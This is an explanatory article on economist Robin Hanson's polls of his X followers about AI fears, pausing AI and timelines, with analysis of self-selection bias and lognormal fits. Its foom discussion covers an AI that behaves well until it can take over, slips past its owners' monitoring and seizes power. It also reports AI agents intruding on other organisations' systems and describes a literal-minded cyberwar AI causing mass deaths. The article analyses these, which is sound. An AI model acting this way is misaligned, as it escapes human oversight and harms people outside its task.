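# Robin Hanson's polls of his Twitter and X followers on AI, 2022–2025

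## Who Robin Hanson is, how he polls his followers and who answers

Robin Hanson is an American economist who often posts short polls to his followers on Twitter, which was renamed X in 2023. He uses the answers in essays and on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Some of his polls from 2022 to 2025 asked what followers feared from artificial intelligence (AI) and when they expected advanced forms of it to arrive. Such polls cost almost nothing and bring answers within hours. However, the percentages describe only the people who happened to see the post and chose to vote, and nobody knows exactly who they are.

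### Hanson and the AI debate

Hanson is an associate professor at George Mason University in Virginia. His university profile page, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists a doctorate in social science, master's degrees in physics and philosophy, and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He is known largely for his work on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. He has worked on them since 1988 and was a principal architect of the first one inside a company, at Xanadu in 1990. Unlike traders in these markets, people who vote in his polls don't lose money when they are wrong.

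His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world full of ems, or brain emulations, which are computer models of particular people's brains that behave as those people would. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for the online magazine Quillette, Hanson argued that ems may long remain more cost-effective than other AI on many important tasks. He thinks this would weaken many fears about AI, at least for people who, like him, see ems as far more human than other kinds of AI.

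He has also long been sceptical of a sudden AI takeover, or "foom", in which one AI improves itself very fast, overtakes everyone else and acts on changed goals. He has disagreed about this since the 2000s with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who once shared a blog with him and argued for taking the scenario seriously. Hanson explained his view in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019. His argument depends on how "lumpy" progress is. If human-level AI came in a single leap, equally likely in any year, with an average wait of two centuries, the chance of it next year would be half a percent, which he argued is high enough to justify preparing now. If AI instead grows out of many small improvements, people will see it coming and can deal with its problems when they understand them better. Hanson thinks the evidence from past progress supports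 the second case. The most-cited papers in a field account for a fairly small share of its citations, and the best locomotives have improved almost smoothly since about 1800. In the interview, three years before ChatGPT, he put human-level AI at least a century away.

Below, "doom" means human extinction or permanent loss of control caused by AI. Foom is one route to it, but a slow loss of control would be doom without foom, and a foom could in principle end well. Hanson's short definition of foom includes doom. In his April 2023 blog post *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, the single AI that fooms goes on to "kill us all". Anyone who chooses foom in that sense is choosing both a mechanism and an outcome.

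A pause is a deliberate halt to the development of more powerful AI, either for a fixed time or indefinitely. Both kinds of proposal were circulating in spring 2023. Hanson wrote in the Quillette essay that ten thousand people had signed a petition for a six-month moratorium by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide shutdown. Many people could accept the first and reject the second, so a poll about "pausing AI" means little unless the reader knows which pause it offered.

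### How an X poll works

According to X's help pages, a poll has two to four options of at most 25 characters each, and the question can be as long as an ordinary post. Each account can vote once. The poll stays open for between five minutes and seven days, with one day as the default. Voters see the running result as soon as they have voted. Nobody, including the poster, can see who voted or how.

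Hanson's one-sentence definition of foom in the April 2023 post takes 114 characters, so a 25-character poll option would cut it off after "a single AI that suddenly". The poll's author can put definitions in the question instead, but a standard 280-character post has room for only about two of that length. A poll that compares several AI dangers therefore has to rely mostly on labels, which voters must interpret for themselves.

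Polls about quantities have a different problem. Voters can't answer "12%" or "2041", so the poll's author has to divide the whole range into four bins before seeing any answers. Hanson's *My Poll, Explained* (2018) describes how this went wrong in a poll about the timing of an accusation against Brett Kavanaugh, then a nominee to the US Supreme Court. The answer was a percentage, and Hanson was unsure where votes would fall, so he made three bins that each spanned a factor of about four or five, and a last one for everything below them. Ideally each bin would have drawn a quarter of the votes. Two-thirds landed in the lowest, and he concluded that he should have offered a wider range. A result like that shows only that the median answer lies somewhere between zero and the top of the lowest bin. For polls on quantities Hanson has used a lognormal fit, as in *Lognormal Priorities* (2020),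 which estimates a median by assuming that the logarithms of the answers follow a bell curve.

The polls also have no built-in "don't know", so an author who wants one must use one of the four options for it. People do choose it. When another academic asked followers how likely a strong backlash against AI was within 20 years, 97 of the 1,203 voters chose something other than a likelihood.

The secrecy of the vote matters most. A professional pollster records each respondent's age, sex, education and often politics. If the sample has too few young women, the pollster counts each young woman's answer more heavily. Hanson can't make this adjustment, because the author of an X poll sees only four percentages and a total. He also can't link one person's votes across two polls. If he asked about foom on Monday and a pause on Tuesday, he couldn't tell whether the people who fear foom are the same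 people who want a pause.

### Who answers

Hanson had about 24,700 followers when he wrote *It's All Data*, his main defence of the polls, and roughly a thousand people, or about 4%, typically answered each question. By April 2023 he gave his following as 77,000 when reporting a poll on AI dangers in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* The academic who asked about a backlash had 124,000 followers and received 1,203 votes, just under 1%. At rates between those two, 77,000 followers would cast 750 to 3,100 votes. Some voters may not be followers, since other accounts can repost a poll to their own readers.

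People choose whether to answer a follower poll, and statisticians call the resulting error self-selection bias. The usual margin of error does not include this bias, because it measures only chance variation and assumes that the pollster picked the respondents at random. For a random sample of 1,000, the margin is about 3 percentage points: 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031.

Suppose an account has 10,000 followers, and 3,000 of them (30%) think AI will probably cause doom. Because they care about the subject, 2% of them vote, compared with 1% of the other 7,000. The poll gets 60 votes from the worried followers and 70 from the rest, so it shows 46% instead of 30%. With ten times as many followers and the same turnout rates, the votes would be 600 and 700, and the result would still be 46%.

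The statistician Xiao-Li Meng has a formula for this. The error of a poll equals

ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

where N is the size of the whole group, n is the number who answered, σ is the spread of opinion in the group, and ρ is the correlation between holding the opinion and answering. In the invented case N is 10,000, n is 130 and σ is 0.46. The error of 16 points then needs a ρ of only 0.04, a correlation so weak that hardly anyone would notice it. A random sample of eight people would have a typical error about as large.

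Jones (2024), in *Meng's Big Data Paradox and the Recent Twitter Poll*, took up the same idea after Elon Musk, the owner of X, asked users to choose between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Trump received 73% of the nearly 5.85 million votes and Harris 27%. In the election that November, they finished within two points of each other in the popular vote.

### What election polls on X reveal about the voters

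Twitter polls about elections can be checked against the actual result. Scarano, Vasudevan and colleagues (2024), in *Election Polls on Social Media*, collected thousands of Twitter polls about the 2020 US presidential race and compared the 1,440 that measured support for the candidates with the election result, exit polls and 192 conventional polls. The Twitter polls leaned heavily towards Trump, and the people who posted them were disproportionately older men. Accounts that took part in election polls were also more likely to be bots. In some polls the public vote count differed from the count the poster saw privately, possibly because of votes bought from online vendors.

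Bought votes are probably a minor worry for Hanson, because few people have a reason to pay for a result on brain emulations. It matters more that the political polls favoured the Republican, even though earlier surveys that Scarano and colleagues cite had found Twitter's American users to be younger and more Democratic than the country (36% identified as Democrats, against 30% of the general population). Anyone guessing the polls' bias from the platform's average user would have got its direction wrong, and the average user is no better guide to the voters in Hanson's polls.

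The same research group followed the 2024 race in UMass Amherst's *Can public support for US presidential candidates be accurately estimated*. Trump averaged 70% to 75% in polls on X. The group traced the excess to the participants' Republican lean and demographics, and corrected for both with regression and post-stratification. This method estimates how support varies with traits such as age and party, then applies those estimates to the mix of traits in the actual electorate. After correction, the two candidates hovered around 50% each.

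The correction is impressive, but the researchers acknowledge that an uninformative method might also return 50% in a close race. They respond that the corrected figures moved with other indicators. After the September 10 debate, for instance, they shifted towards Harris, as did prediction markets and the forecasting site 538. However, the corrected polls and 538 differed considerably in August and September. The researchers say more research is needed before anyone relies on such figures as forecasts.

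Correcting Hanson's polls in the same way would require some information about the people who took part. X doesn't show who voted, so for the 2020 polls Scarano and colleagues used software to guess the age, gender and politics of the people whose accounts had liked or reposted each poll. A human coder checked a sample of accounts and agreed with about nine in ten of the guesses. The researchers also had many polls on one question, posted by people with different audiences, and they knew the make-up of the electorate they were adjusting the results to match.

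Hanson's polls show vote totals and percentages. One could in principle list the accounts that liked them, but these may be few and may differ from the people who voted without liking them. Hanson noticed in 2018 that the people who replied to his Kavanaugh poll seemed to hold different views from those who only voted. X made such research harder in 2023 when it closed the data access that academics had used.

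Researchers running a conventional survey get round this problem by asking respondents about themselves. Pollard, Robbins and Griswold (2026), at the research organisation RAND, tested whether weighting could make the results from a volunteer sample of Twitter users match those from a random sample. They gave the same questionnaire to 949 Twitter users and to 2,001 people in the random sample. No comparable data exist for the voters in Hanson's polls, so the poll results can't be corrected in this way.

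### Why Hanson polls anyway

In *It's All Data*, Hanson concedes that the followers who answer do not represent his country, his profession or even Twitter users. But he argues that any observation can count as evidence if it is given the right weight. He points out that psychologists run experiments on whoever answers a notice at the local university, and people still call it science. Twitter polls are also much cheaper for him than other polls, and posting a question takes him a minute. He does not always rely on the answers, and wrote of the Kavanaugh poll that he "didn't intend to give it much weight".

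He gives two more specific reasons, which do not apply equally well to AI. One is that many of his questions concern human behaviour in general, where one group of people may serve as well as another. This is plausible for some questions about everyday motives, but much less so for opinions about AI, which surely depend on what people have read. Hanson wrote a book on brain emulations, and his followers' reading is probably unusual.

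The other, better reason is that someone who keeps polling the same crowd can compare its answers to the same question asked a year later or in slightly different words. If the crowd's slant stays constant, it largely cancels out in the comparison. This works best over days or weeks. Hanson's following tripled between *It's All Data* and April 2023, and Jones notes a clear shift to the right on the platform after Musk bought it in October 2022. A change between a 2022 poll and a 2025 poll could therefore come from new opinions or from different people answering.

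Others have defended internet polls on related grounds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Twitter Polls Evidence Is Evidence* that they are informative to a reader who allows for who answers. Scott Alexander, also a blogger, argues in *Selection Bias Is A Fact Of Life* (2022) that self-selection ruins attempts to measure what share of the public believes something but often does little harm to correlations, such as whether people who believe one thing also tend to believe another. His argument gives Hanson's polls only limited support, because they produce shares. X also keeps individual votes secret, so one voter's answers to different polls can't be correlated.

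Hanson challenges his critics to post the same question to their own followers and see whether the answer changes, but he says almost nobody has done so. This is a fair test that would supply some of the varied audiences the election researchers relied on. It is imperfect, though, because people who have seen the first result may vote to confirm or spoil it.

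## What followers feared from AI, and what they and Hanson said about pausing it

### The 2023 poll on AI fears

In spring 2023 Hanson asked his followers which danger from AI they feared most. Most respondents chose foom, a scenario he had argued against since 2008. He reported the result in his Quillette essay of 14 April 2023 and in a blog post around the same time. Arjun Panickssery (2023) reposted excerpts of the essay that day under the title *"What Are Reasonable AI Fears?" by Robin Hanson, 2023-04-23*. The date in that title is wrong.

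Hanson gave no wording, options, vote count or percentages in either place, so it isn't clear what the alternatives to foom were. His essay discusses at least eight other fears before foom, and an X poll allows only four options, so he must have merged some fears, left some out or run several polls.

Hanson's essay starts with the fears he finds most reasonable. He expects many competing firms to supply AI under ordinary law, with fast but mostly gradual change. When an AI misbehaves, the harm usually falls on its maker and customers, so both have reason to test it. The worst failures would resemble a military coup or a manager stealing from a firm's owners. He would extend liability law to cases where outsiders might get hurt.

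Hanson takes sudden mass unemployment more seriously. People who own AIs, or the hardware, energy and land that AIs need, would grow rich. Almost everyone else would lose their wages, and without enough charity most humans might starve. He thinks this is not the most likely course, but likely enough to prepare for. Some people propose that each government tax local AI activity and pay its citizens a basic income. Hanson objects that the new economy might be very unevenly spread around the world. He prefers insurance that pays out from a worldwide portfolio of AI-related assets, and only if AI suddenly takes most jobs.

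Hanson also considers whether AIs might revolt. Because AIs are easy to copy, competition would hold their wages near subsistence, so leaving them free would cost people little, and free AIs would have less to rebel against. A coalition of AIs might still try to seize everything. Hanson thinks the main deterrents would be legal punishment and the risk of becoming the next target, as they are for human coalitions. Even without violence, AIs might slowly come to own most of the world's wealth, leaving humans comfortable but no longer in charge.

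The followers who chose foom over such dangers didn't necessarily think it likely, and may even have agreed with Hanson about the odds. How much people fear an outcome depends on how bad it would be as well as how likely it is. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, so someone who gives foom those odds may reasonably fear it more than a near-certain loss of jobs.

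The winning option may also have been broader than the scenario Hanson went on to criticise. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, suggested under *Linkpost: What Are Reasonable AI Fears? by Robin Hanson, 2023* that the popular answer included many slower takeovers. If so, some of the votes were for dangers that his argument about foom does not address. Nobody can settle this without the poll's wording, but the commenter's guess is plausible because Hanson's full definition of foom is far too long for a poll option.

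Geoffrey Miller described another such danger in a comment preserved on Panickssery's page. In his scenario, a government in a crisis tells an AI that excels at cyberwarfare to weaken an enemy's ability to attack. The AI follows its instructions literally and wrecks power plants, dams and air traffic control, and the enemy retaliates with its own AI. Millions die, though no AI has improved itself or turned on its owners. Miller thought such a disaster much more likely in the following decade or so than a takeover by foom.

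### Hanson's case against foom

Hanson puts the probability of foom at "much less than one percent" because it requires several unlikely things to happen together. He doesn't give a figure for each. If there were six independent conditions, for example, each with a 40% chance, the chance that all six hold would be 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%. The result depends heavily on how many conditions foom needs and whether they are independent, and his critics dispute both.

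Hanson first doubts that an AI trying to improve itself would find a far faster way to do so than any earlier method, because he thinks technology rarely advances in such leaps. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Luke Muehlhauser quotes on his website, Hanson argued that in 60 years of AI research, a system's high-level design had made only a modest difference to its performance, and that better hardware seemed to drive progress in algorithms. If so, a brilliant new design is unlikely to put one project far ahead. He later conceded in the blog post *Foom Update* that newer systems suggest that design has a substantial influence, though not obviously more than in most earlier AI. He added that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best, which he took as weak evidence against one system pulling far ahead.

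The new method must also work across a very wide range of tasks, and keep working while the AI's abilities grow by many orders of magnitude. Hanson says technologies that improve abilities broadly are rare too. Vasco Grilo replied on Panickssery's page that sudden advances and broad ones look strongly correlated, because an AI able to improve itself would progress fast. For example, if a sudden leap and a broadly useful method each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If 60% of sudden leaps in self-improvement would also be broad, the chance of both is 6%. Grilo's point is good, but it covers only two of the conditions, and a very small probability may still be small after a sixfold increase.

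Next, one project must keep its powerful method to itself, and its owners must fail to notice what their AI is becoming. Hanson thinks this quite unlikely, because the owners would be testing and monitoring a very profitable product. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a LessWrong post criticising an earlier piece of his, prompted a long exchange about this. A commenter who appears to be Hanson argued that critics could not use the AI's superintelligence to explain why its owners missed its early growth, since it becomes superintelligent only afterwards. Another commenter replied that the owners could miss it even without superintelligence, because developers do not know what their models can do before or during training, or for some time afterwards, and ordinary software is full of faults that nobody catches. A third noted that the Heartbleed flaw went unnoticed for about two years and Log4Shell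 for about seven, though much of the internet relied on the affected code.

Someone who appears to be Hanson replied that firms track their revenue closely and would investigate if customers began to leave. This argument applies to a product that gets steadily worse, but much less to an AI that behaves well until it is ready to take over, as his opponent pointed out.

Foom also requires an AI that pursues its own goals instead of serving as a tool, and Hanson does not find it obvious that capable AIs become such agents. A commenter on the LessWrong linkpost said in 2023 that AI agents already existed and that more would follow, because a program could call a language model repeatedly. More did follow, and Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, describes several incidents in which agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations'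 systems. An agent that oversteps during a task is still some way from one that generally pursues its own goals, but Hanson's doubt is less convincing than it was in 2023.

Finally, Hanson's version of foom has the AI's goals change radically as it grows. The same LessWrong commenter thought this unnecessary, because the AI's goals might be wrong before it starts to grow. Yudkowsky's definition, as quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, supports the commenter because it doesn't include changing goals. He meant a fast, local increase in capability, over weeks or hours, that leaves one AI far smarter than anything else around. In the example with six conditions, dropping one raises the chance from 0.4% to 1%.

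These disputes stem from a disagreement about what counts as evidence. Hanson estimates how often something will happen from how often similar things have happened before. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argues for reasoning from causes instead. To predict whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would end humanity, one would work out the effects of the blast and the loss of the region. It would not help to know that past economic transformations took years while a bomb takes minutes. In a reply that appears to be his, Hanson said that his critic offered no other basis for estimating the rates and appealed only to uncertainty. That complaint is fair. The bomb example is persuasive because physicists know how bombs work, but nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI would improve itself. The lack of such a theory also makes a figure as low as "much less than one percent" hard to defend.

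### Fear of AI as fear of the future

In the blog post, Hanson offers a different explanation of his followers' answer. He suggests that they fear foom mostly for the reasons they would fear any distant future they saw clearly. He assumes that human cultures can vary enormously, that they have changed over the past 100,000 years at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, our descendants will soon, perhaps while we are still alive, have values very unlike ours and be more powerful than we are. In the language of AI safety, they would be "unaligned" even if nobody ever built an AI.

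Hanson finds three main differences between this future and foom. In foom, people make their descendants out of metal and mathematics instead of having children. The change also comes much faster, which he considers implausible. Finally, a single AI advances instead of the whole world, so the property rights of obsolete humans are less likely to survive. He concedes that this last difference matters, because when a whole society changes, older minds might at least retire and live off their investments. But he doubts they could count on that if a decade brought as much cultural change as a thousand years do now.

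One reader pointed out that Hanson had left "all humans die" off the list of differences. The omission matters because someone can accept grandchildren with strange values and still object to being killed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has also disputed the claim that fear of AI is merely bias against the unfamiliar.

In two notes added to the post, Hanson wrote that most people who responded seemed to worry far more about unaligned AI than about unaligned humans, because they assumed that humans would always share more of their values. He thought they could not explain much about why. He said their assumption implied that human descendants are far less likely to kill the generations before them, even if culture changes much faster, and he asked readers how sure they were of that.

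The comparison weakens one argument for singling out AI, since future humans may also turn out very alien. It doesn't make foom less dangerous, and a reader persuaded by it might end up worried about both AI and future humans.

### Hanson and his followers on a pause

In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause training for at least six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write safety rules meant to make later systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

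Hanson opposed pausing AI. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that Hanson saw little risk from AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, and argued that only an indefinite pause could "ensure safety". Hanson also polled his followers about a pause. Mowshowitz described them as "mostly opposed" but did not give the poll's wording or the number of votes. No poll by Hanson asking his followers about the probability of doom can be sourced.

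Hanson's followers feared foom most but opposed the letter, possibly because different people voted in the two polls. X keeps votes secret, so this can't be checked. Some followers may have found foom terrifying but too unlikely to act on, and others may have thought a six-month pause useless. Yudkowsky, who expected AI to kill everyone, refused to sign because the letter asked for far too little, so a "no" vote could have come from someone who wanted a permanent pause.

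In the Quillette essay, Hanson also repeated his advice to wait until people understand AI's problems better. He wrote that the AI of the day was too weak to do much harm and that people hardly knew what future AI would look like. A commenter on the LessWrong linkpost objected that he had left out the other side's reason for not waiting, which is that people might get only one attempt at controlling the first AI able to defeat them. Whether that is true depends largely on whether AI improves in one leap (foom), which may leave no small failures to learn from. If it improves gradually, people can learn from a series of such failures, and Hanson's advice makes sense.

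Hanson returned to the subject in a 2026 blog post, *This Time Is Always Different*. He argues that the last few centuries brought many huge changes, most of them unprecedented in some respect. Opponents often blocked a change in some large region for a time, he says, and those regions did badly on average. He therefore wants concrete reasons to expect AI to be worse than earlier changes. Of the reasons people usually give, he rejects the claims that AIs are an alien species, that they will merge into a single agent and that their effects can't be forecast. He would handle job losses with insurance and use legal liability to modestly deter the worse scenarios. The remaining differences, such as greater speed or the lack of DNA, do not seem to him to set AI apart from past changes.

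Hanson's objection to a pause is partly political. He knows of no committee with the power to hold back a big change that waited until the change looked safe and then allowed it. Such committees have typically kept blocking. Enforcing a pause worldwide would require powers that he finds frightening, and the committee would learn little during the pause, because most knowledge about AI comes from using it.

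Readers raised several objections. One noted that the record consists of regions that blocked a technology while others adopted it, so people could see what those regions lost by refusing. In a global pause, no region would go ahead, so there would be nothing to compare. Another reader suspected a selection effect. If opponents usually win when they are right, the harmful changes never happen, and the ones that do happen look good in hindsight. Hanson's evidence partly answers this objection because he also counts the places where opponents won, though it would answer it better if the post named those places.

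When a reader asked for an example of a change blocked indefinitely, someone who appears to be Hanson named nuclear energy. The reader responded with an unverified count of 94 working reactors in the United States and 63 in China. The reply was that the potential had been vastly larger. That may be true, but then the example shows only that opponents held the technology back, which is a weaker claim than the post makes.

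Hanson calls AIs our descendants and says they learn our values, including some respect for ancestors, from the texts we train them on. He admits a risk that they will kill us but says it is "hardly something to expect". A reader objected that the history of evolution is full of such cases. The reply, again apparently from Hanson, was that expecting an event means giving it more than a 50% chance. By that standard, someone who put the risk at 30% could also say they didn't expect it. Hanson's estimate for foom was far lower, but it covered only one way in which AI might kill everyone, and the 2026 post gives no figure for the total risk.

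### What surveys of the public found

Professional pollsters have since asked the American public related questions. The Argument, an online magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, while only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, which means that only about one in thirteen of those who thought extinction likely did name it.

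The 27% is not comparable with Hanson's result because The Argument's voters judged whether extinction was likely, while Hanson's followers chose the AI danger they feared most. His poll also does not show how much AI worried them compared with issues such as war or the cost of living. Jain's figures suggest that fear of an AI danger and concern about AI relative to other issues can differ widely.

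On pausing, Hendrix collected five national polls from 2026, all with different wording.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | AI companies should slow down (43%) or stop (12%) | 55% |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | AI companies should slow down (47%) or stop (30%) until their systems' safety can be evaluated | 77% |
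| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |

Quinnipiac and CBS both offered "stop" as an answer in polls about a week apart, but two and a half times as many people chose it in Quinnipiac's. The wording probably explains much of the gap. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to stop "powerful" systems until someone had evaluated their safety, which sounds temporary and sensible. CBS's option was to end development, with no condition for resuming it. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports another kind of question, about a bill in Congress that combined a pause with a ban on superintelligence.

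None of these pollsters asked about the six-month halt to training that the 2023 letter proposed. The public in 2026 seems much more eager to slow AI than Hanson's followers were in March 2023. The followers were an unusual group, but they also voted more than three years earlier, before AI agents had broken into anyone's systems, and on a proposal that even some of the people most afraid of AI rejected.

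## When followers expected advanced AI, and whether brain emulations would come first

There are no sourceable polls from 2022 to 2025 in which Hanson asked his followers when they expected advanced AI. The sourceable polls on this question are from July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. They covered both brain emulations and other AI, so they give some idea of which his followers expected first.

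### The 2020 polls

In *Future Timeline, in Econ Growth Units*, Hanson (2020) reported 20 Twitter polls about the distant future, with 95 to 175 votes each. He did not ask what year events would happen, because people who expect progress to speed up sharply, but aren't sure when, will give almost the same year for everything after the speed-up. Their answers would mostly measure when they expect the speed-up to start.

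Instead, he asked how much the world economy would grow before each event first happened. Voters were to assume that growth would continue and to give their median guess. The first three options were growth by a factor of less than 100, 100 to 10,000, and 10,000 to 1 million. The last combined anything larger with "never". (The post prints it as ">10M or never", presumably a slip for 1M.)

To turn these factors into dates, Hanson assumed that the economy would keep growing tenfold every 52 years, as it had between 1966 and 2018:

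year = 2018 + 52 × log₁₀(growth factor)

On this assumption, the median dates for three AI events fell between 2165 and 2181, which corresponds to growth factors of about 670 to 1,350. The events were the appearance of ems, AI earning nine times as much as humans, and AI earning nine times as much as humans and ems combined.

These dates are based on steady economic growth, so followers may not have expected to wait until 2165. A follower who thought the economy would start doubling every year in 2050 would have expected it to have grown by a factor of 670 by 2057. That follower would have chosen the same option as someone who expected steady growth and a date of 2165.

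The polls don't show a clear order either. With so few votes, chance alone could move each percentage by 7 to 10 points even in a random sample, so a gap of 16 years between medians probably means little. No one can count how many followers expected ems first, because X doesn't link a person's votes across polls. Hanson found it implausible that the dates were so close. He thought it was obvious that competing with ems would be much harder for AI than competing with humans, yet his followers had answered as if the two were almost the same problem.

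### How the lognormal fit works

Hanson got these medians from a lognormal fit. He was still using this method in early 2025, when an Overcoming Bias post gave "(lognormal fit) median estimates" from some new X polls. It isn't clear whether any of those polls were about AI.

For example, in an invented poll on how many years remain until some form of AI arrives, 30% of voters choose under 10 years, 40% choose 10 to 30, 20% choose 30 to 100, and 10% choose over 100. The median must lie between 10 and 30 years, and the fit estimates where in that range.

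The first step is to add up the shares below each cut-point. The second is to convert each total to z, the corresponding number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve.

| Cut-point (years) | Share below it | z | Natural logarithm of the years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | −0.52 | 2.30 |
| 30 | 70% | 0.52 | 3.40 |
| 100 | 90% | 1.28 | 4.61 |

If the logarithms of the answers follow a bell curve, the points lie on a straight line:

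ln(years) = ln(median) + σ × z

where σ measures how widely the answers are spread. The median is where z is zero. The first two cut-points are equally far from it on either side, so its logarithm is halfway between theirs, at 2.85. That gives a median of about 17 years.

The line through those two points implies that 95% of answers should be under 100 years, but only 90% were. A least-squares line uses all three points and minimizes the sum of the squared errors. The average z is 0.43 and the average logarithm is 3.44. The products of each point's distances from these two averages add up to 2.07, and the squared distances in z add up to 1.64, so the slope is 2.07 / 1.64 = 1.26. The line crosses z = 0 at 3.44 − 1.26 × 0.43 = 2.90, which gives a new median of about 18 years.

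The two medians are close because the cut-points on either side of them are close. The top of the range is much less certain, since "over 100 years" could mean 101 years, 10,000 years or never. For the 2020 polls, Hanson's fit also included a chance that the event never happens. In the invented example, a "never" share of about 8% makes the curve match all the percentages exactly and lowers the median for the remaining answers to about 15 years. Voters couldn't choose "never", so this share is an estimate, based on more people choosing the top range than the bell curve allows.

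Hanson's own figures have the same weakness. The fits gave a 6% chance that AI never beats humans, 12% that brain emulations (ems) never appear and 19% that AI never beats ems. Each fit estimates three unknowns (the median, the spread and the chance of "never") from a four-option poll, which gives only three independent percentages. The fit can usually match the votes perfectly, so a close match doesn't show that the assumed bell curve is right.

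Hanson thought most of these chances were too high. One of the other polls implied a 22% chance that economic growth never slows down, which he called crazy because the universe has limited energy and matter. He suggested offering "never" as a separate answer or adding options for much larger growth factors, but an X poll has no room for them.

The open top range matters even more for averages. In August 2020, Hanson's post *Lognormal Priorities* reported polls on how many people should work full-time on various problems. For the "surprise sudden arrival of very advanced AI", it gives a median of 680 workers and an average of about 400,000, but not the answer options or the number of votes. In a lognormal distribution, the average is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), which is about 650 for the fitted σ of 3.6. The 400,000 therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve at the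 top, where a four-option poll provides the least information. The median is more trustworthy. In that first summer of the Covid-19 pandemic, it was slightly below the 840 workers that followers wanted for air conditioners that add more fresh air.

A poll median also differs from one forecaster's 50% date, the year by which that person thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The poll median is the year with half the voters' answers before it and half after. The spread in a fit measures how much voters disagree, which may be more or less than how unsure each of them is. If every voter named 2060 but thought 2035 and 2120 quite possible, the poll would show perfect agreement and none of their uncertainty.

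### Hanson's own dates

In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson himself estimated a 50% chance that a machine would match or exceed most humans in every intellectual domain by roughly 2150. The piece is undated but treats the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as current news. He was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not come within thirty years and offered to bet on it.

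In 1983, as a graduate student, Hanson read about impressive AI demonstrations, wrongly concluded that machines were close to human ability, and left his course to work on AI in Silicon Valley. He now says that such demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950. He prefers to track AI's share of the world's income, which he considered very low and rising very slowly.

Hanson also bases his long timeline on an informal survey he began in 2012. He asked AI researchers how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. According to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, they generally said less than 10%, and only one had seen progress accelerate. At 10% per twenty years, the remaining 90% would take 180 years. This calculation assumes a constant pace and that researchers know how far away the goal is, though Hanson says people judge such distances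 badly.

He later added a reason why human-level AI might take longer still. In Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he argues that innovation rises and falls with the size of the world economy, which will shrink once falling fertility reduces the population. Suppose the economy has been doubling every D years and then starts to halve every H years. All the innovation that would ever come from the shrinking economy equals what T more years of growth would have brought:

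T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

With D at 23.9 years and H at 60, T is about 43 years. If the decline starts in 30 years, the world can expect about 73 more years' worth of innovation at the usual pace. Other fertility rates give 58 to 92 years' worth. After that, innovation might stop for centuries. Hanson thought human-level AI would be "quite a challenge" to reach in time, and if he still expected it around 2150, he must have thought it would probably arrive too late.

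Events have weakened his case for a long wait. He bet that the GPT line of language models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. By autumn 2024, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave him a 1% chance of winning. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying newer ones, Karpathy had never felt so far behind as a programmer. These agents were doing work that people are paid for, unlike most of the demonstrations Hanson remembers.

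Hanson may also have changed his mind, but no newer date from him can be sourced. When readers of his 2026 post on pausing AI asked whether he now expected AGI sooner, someone, apparently Hanson, replied on Overcoming Bias that he had said nothing about timescales in the post.

### The bets on ems

Hanson has bet at least twice that brain emulations will come before other AGI. His first bet, with Joshua Fox, is that the first AGI to dominate humans will be closely based on emulations of human brains. The bet is settled when non-biological minds of at least human level control more computing power than ordinary humans do, counting human brains as part of the humans' total. Fox pays if emulation-based minds hold the larger share of the machines' computing power at that point, and Hanson pays if other AGI does. The loser owes whatever $3,000 invested in a fund like the S&P 500 at the time of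 the bet is worth by then.

The two later agreed to judge borderline cases by whether the outcome is closer to a copy of the specific cell connections in a particular human brain or to general algorithms of the kind that AI journals were publishing at the time. Language models are surely closer to the algorithms, so Fox would win if their successors came to dominate. The bet is void if its terms no longer make sense.

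Hanson argues that complex systems adapted to their surroundings, such as cities, languages and legal codes, are very expensive to rebuild from scratch. The human mind is one of the most intricate of these systems, and the economy is adapted to it in great detail, so copying it should work better than reinventing it. Brain emulations would require cheap computers, sufficiently detailed brain scans and models of every type of brain cell. He told Scientific American in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that all three would probably be good enough within roughly a century.

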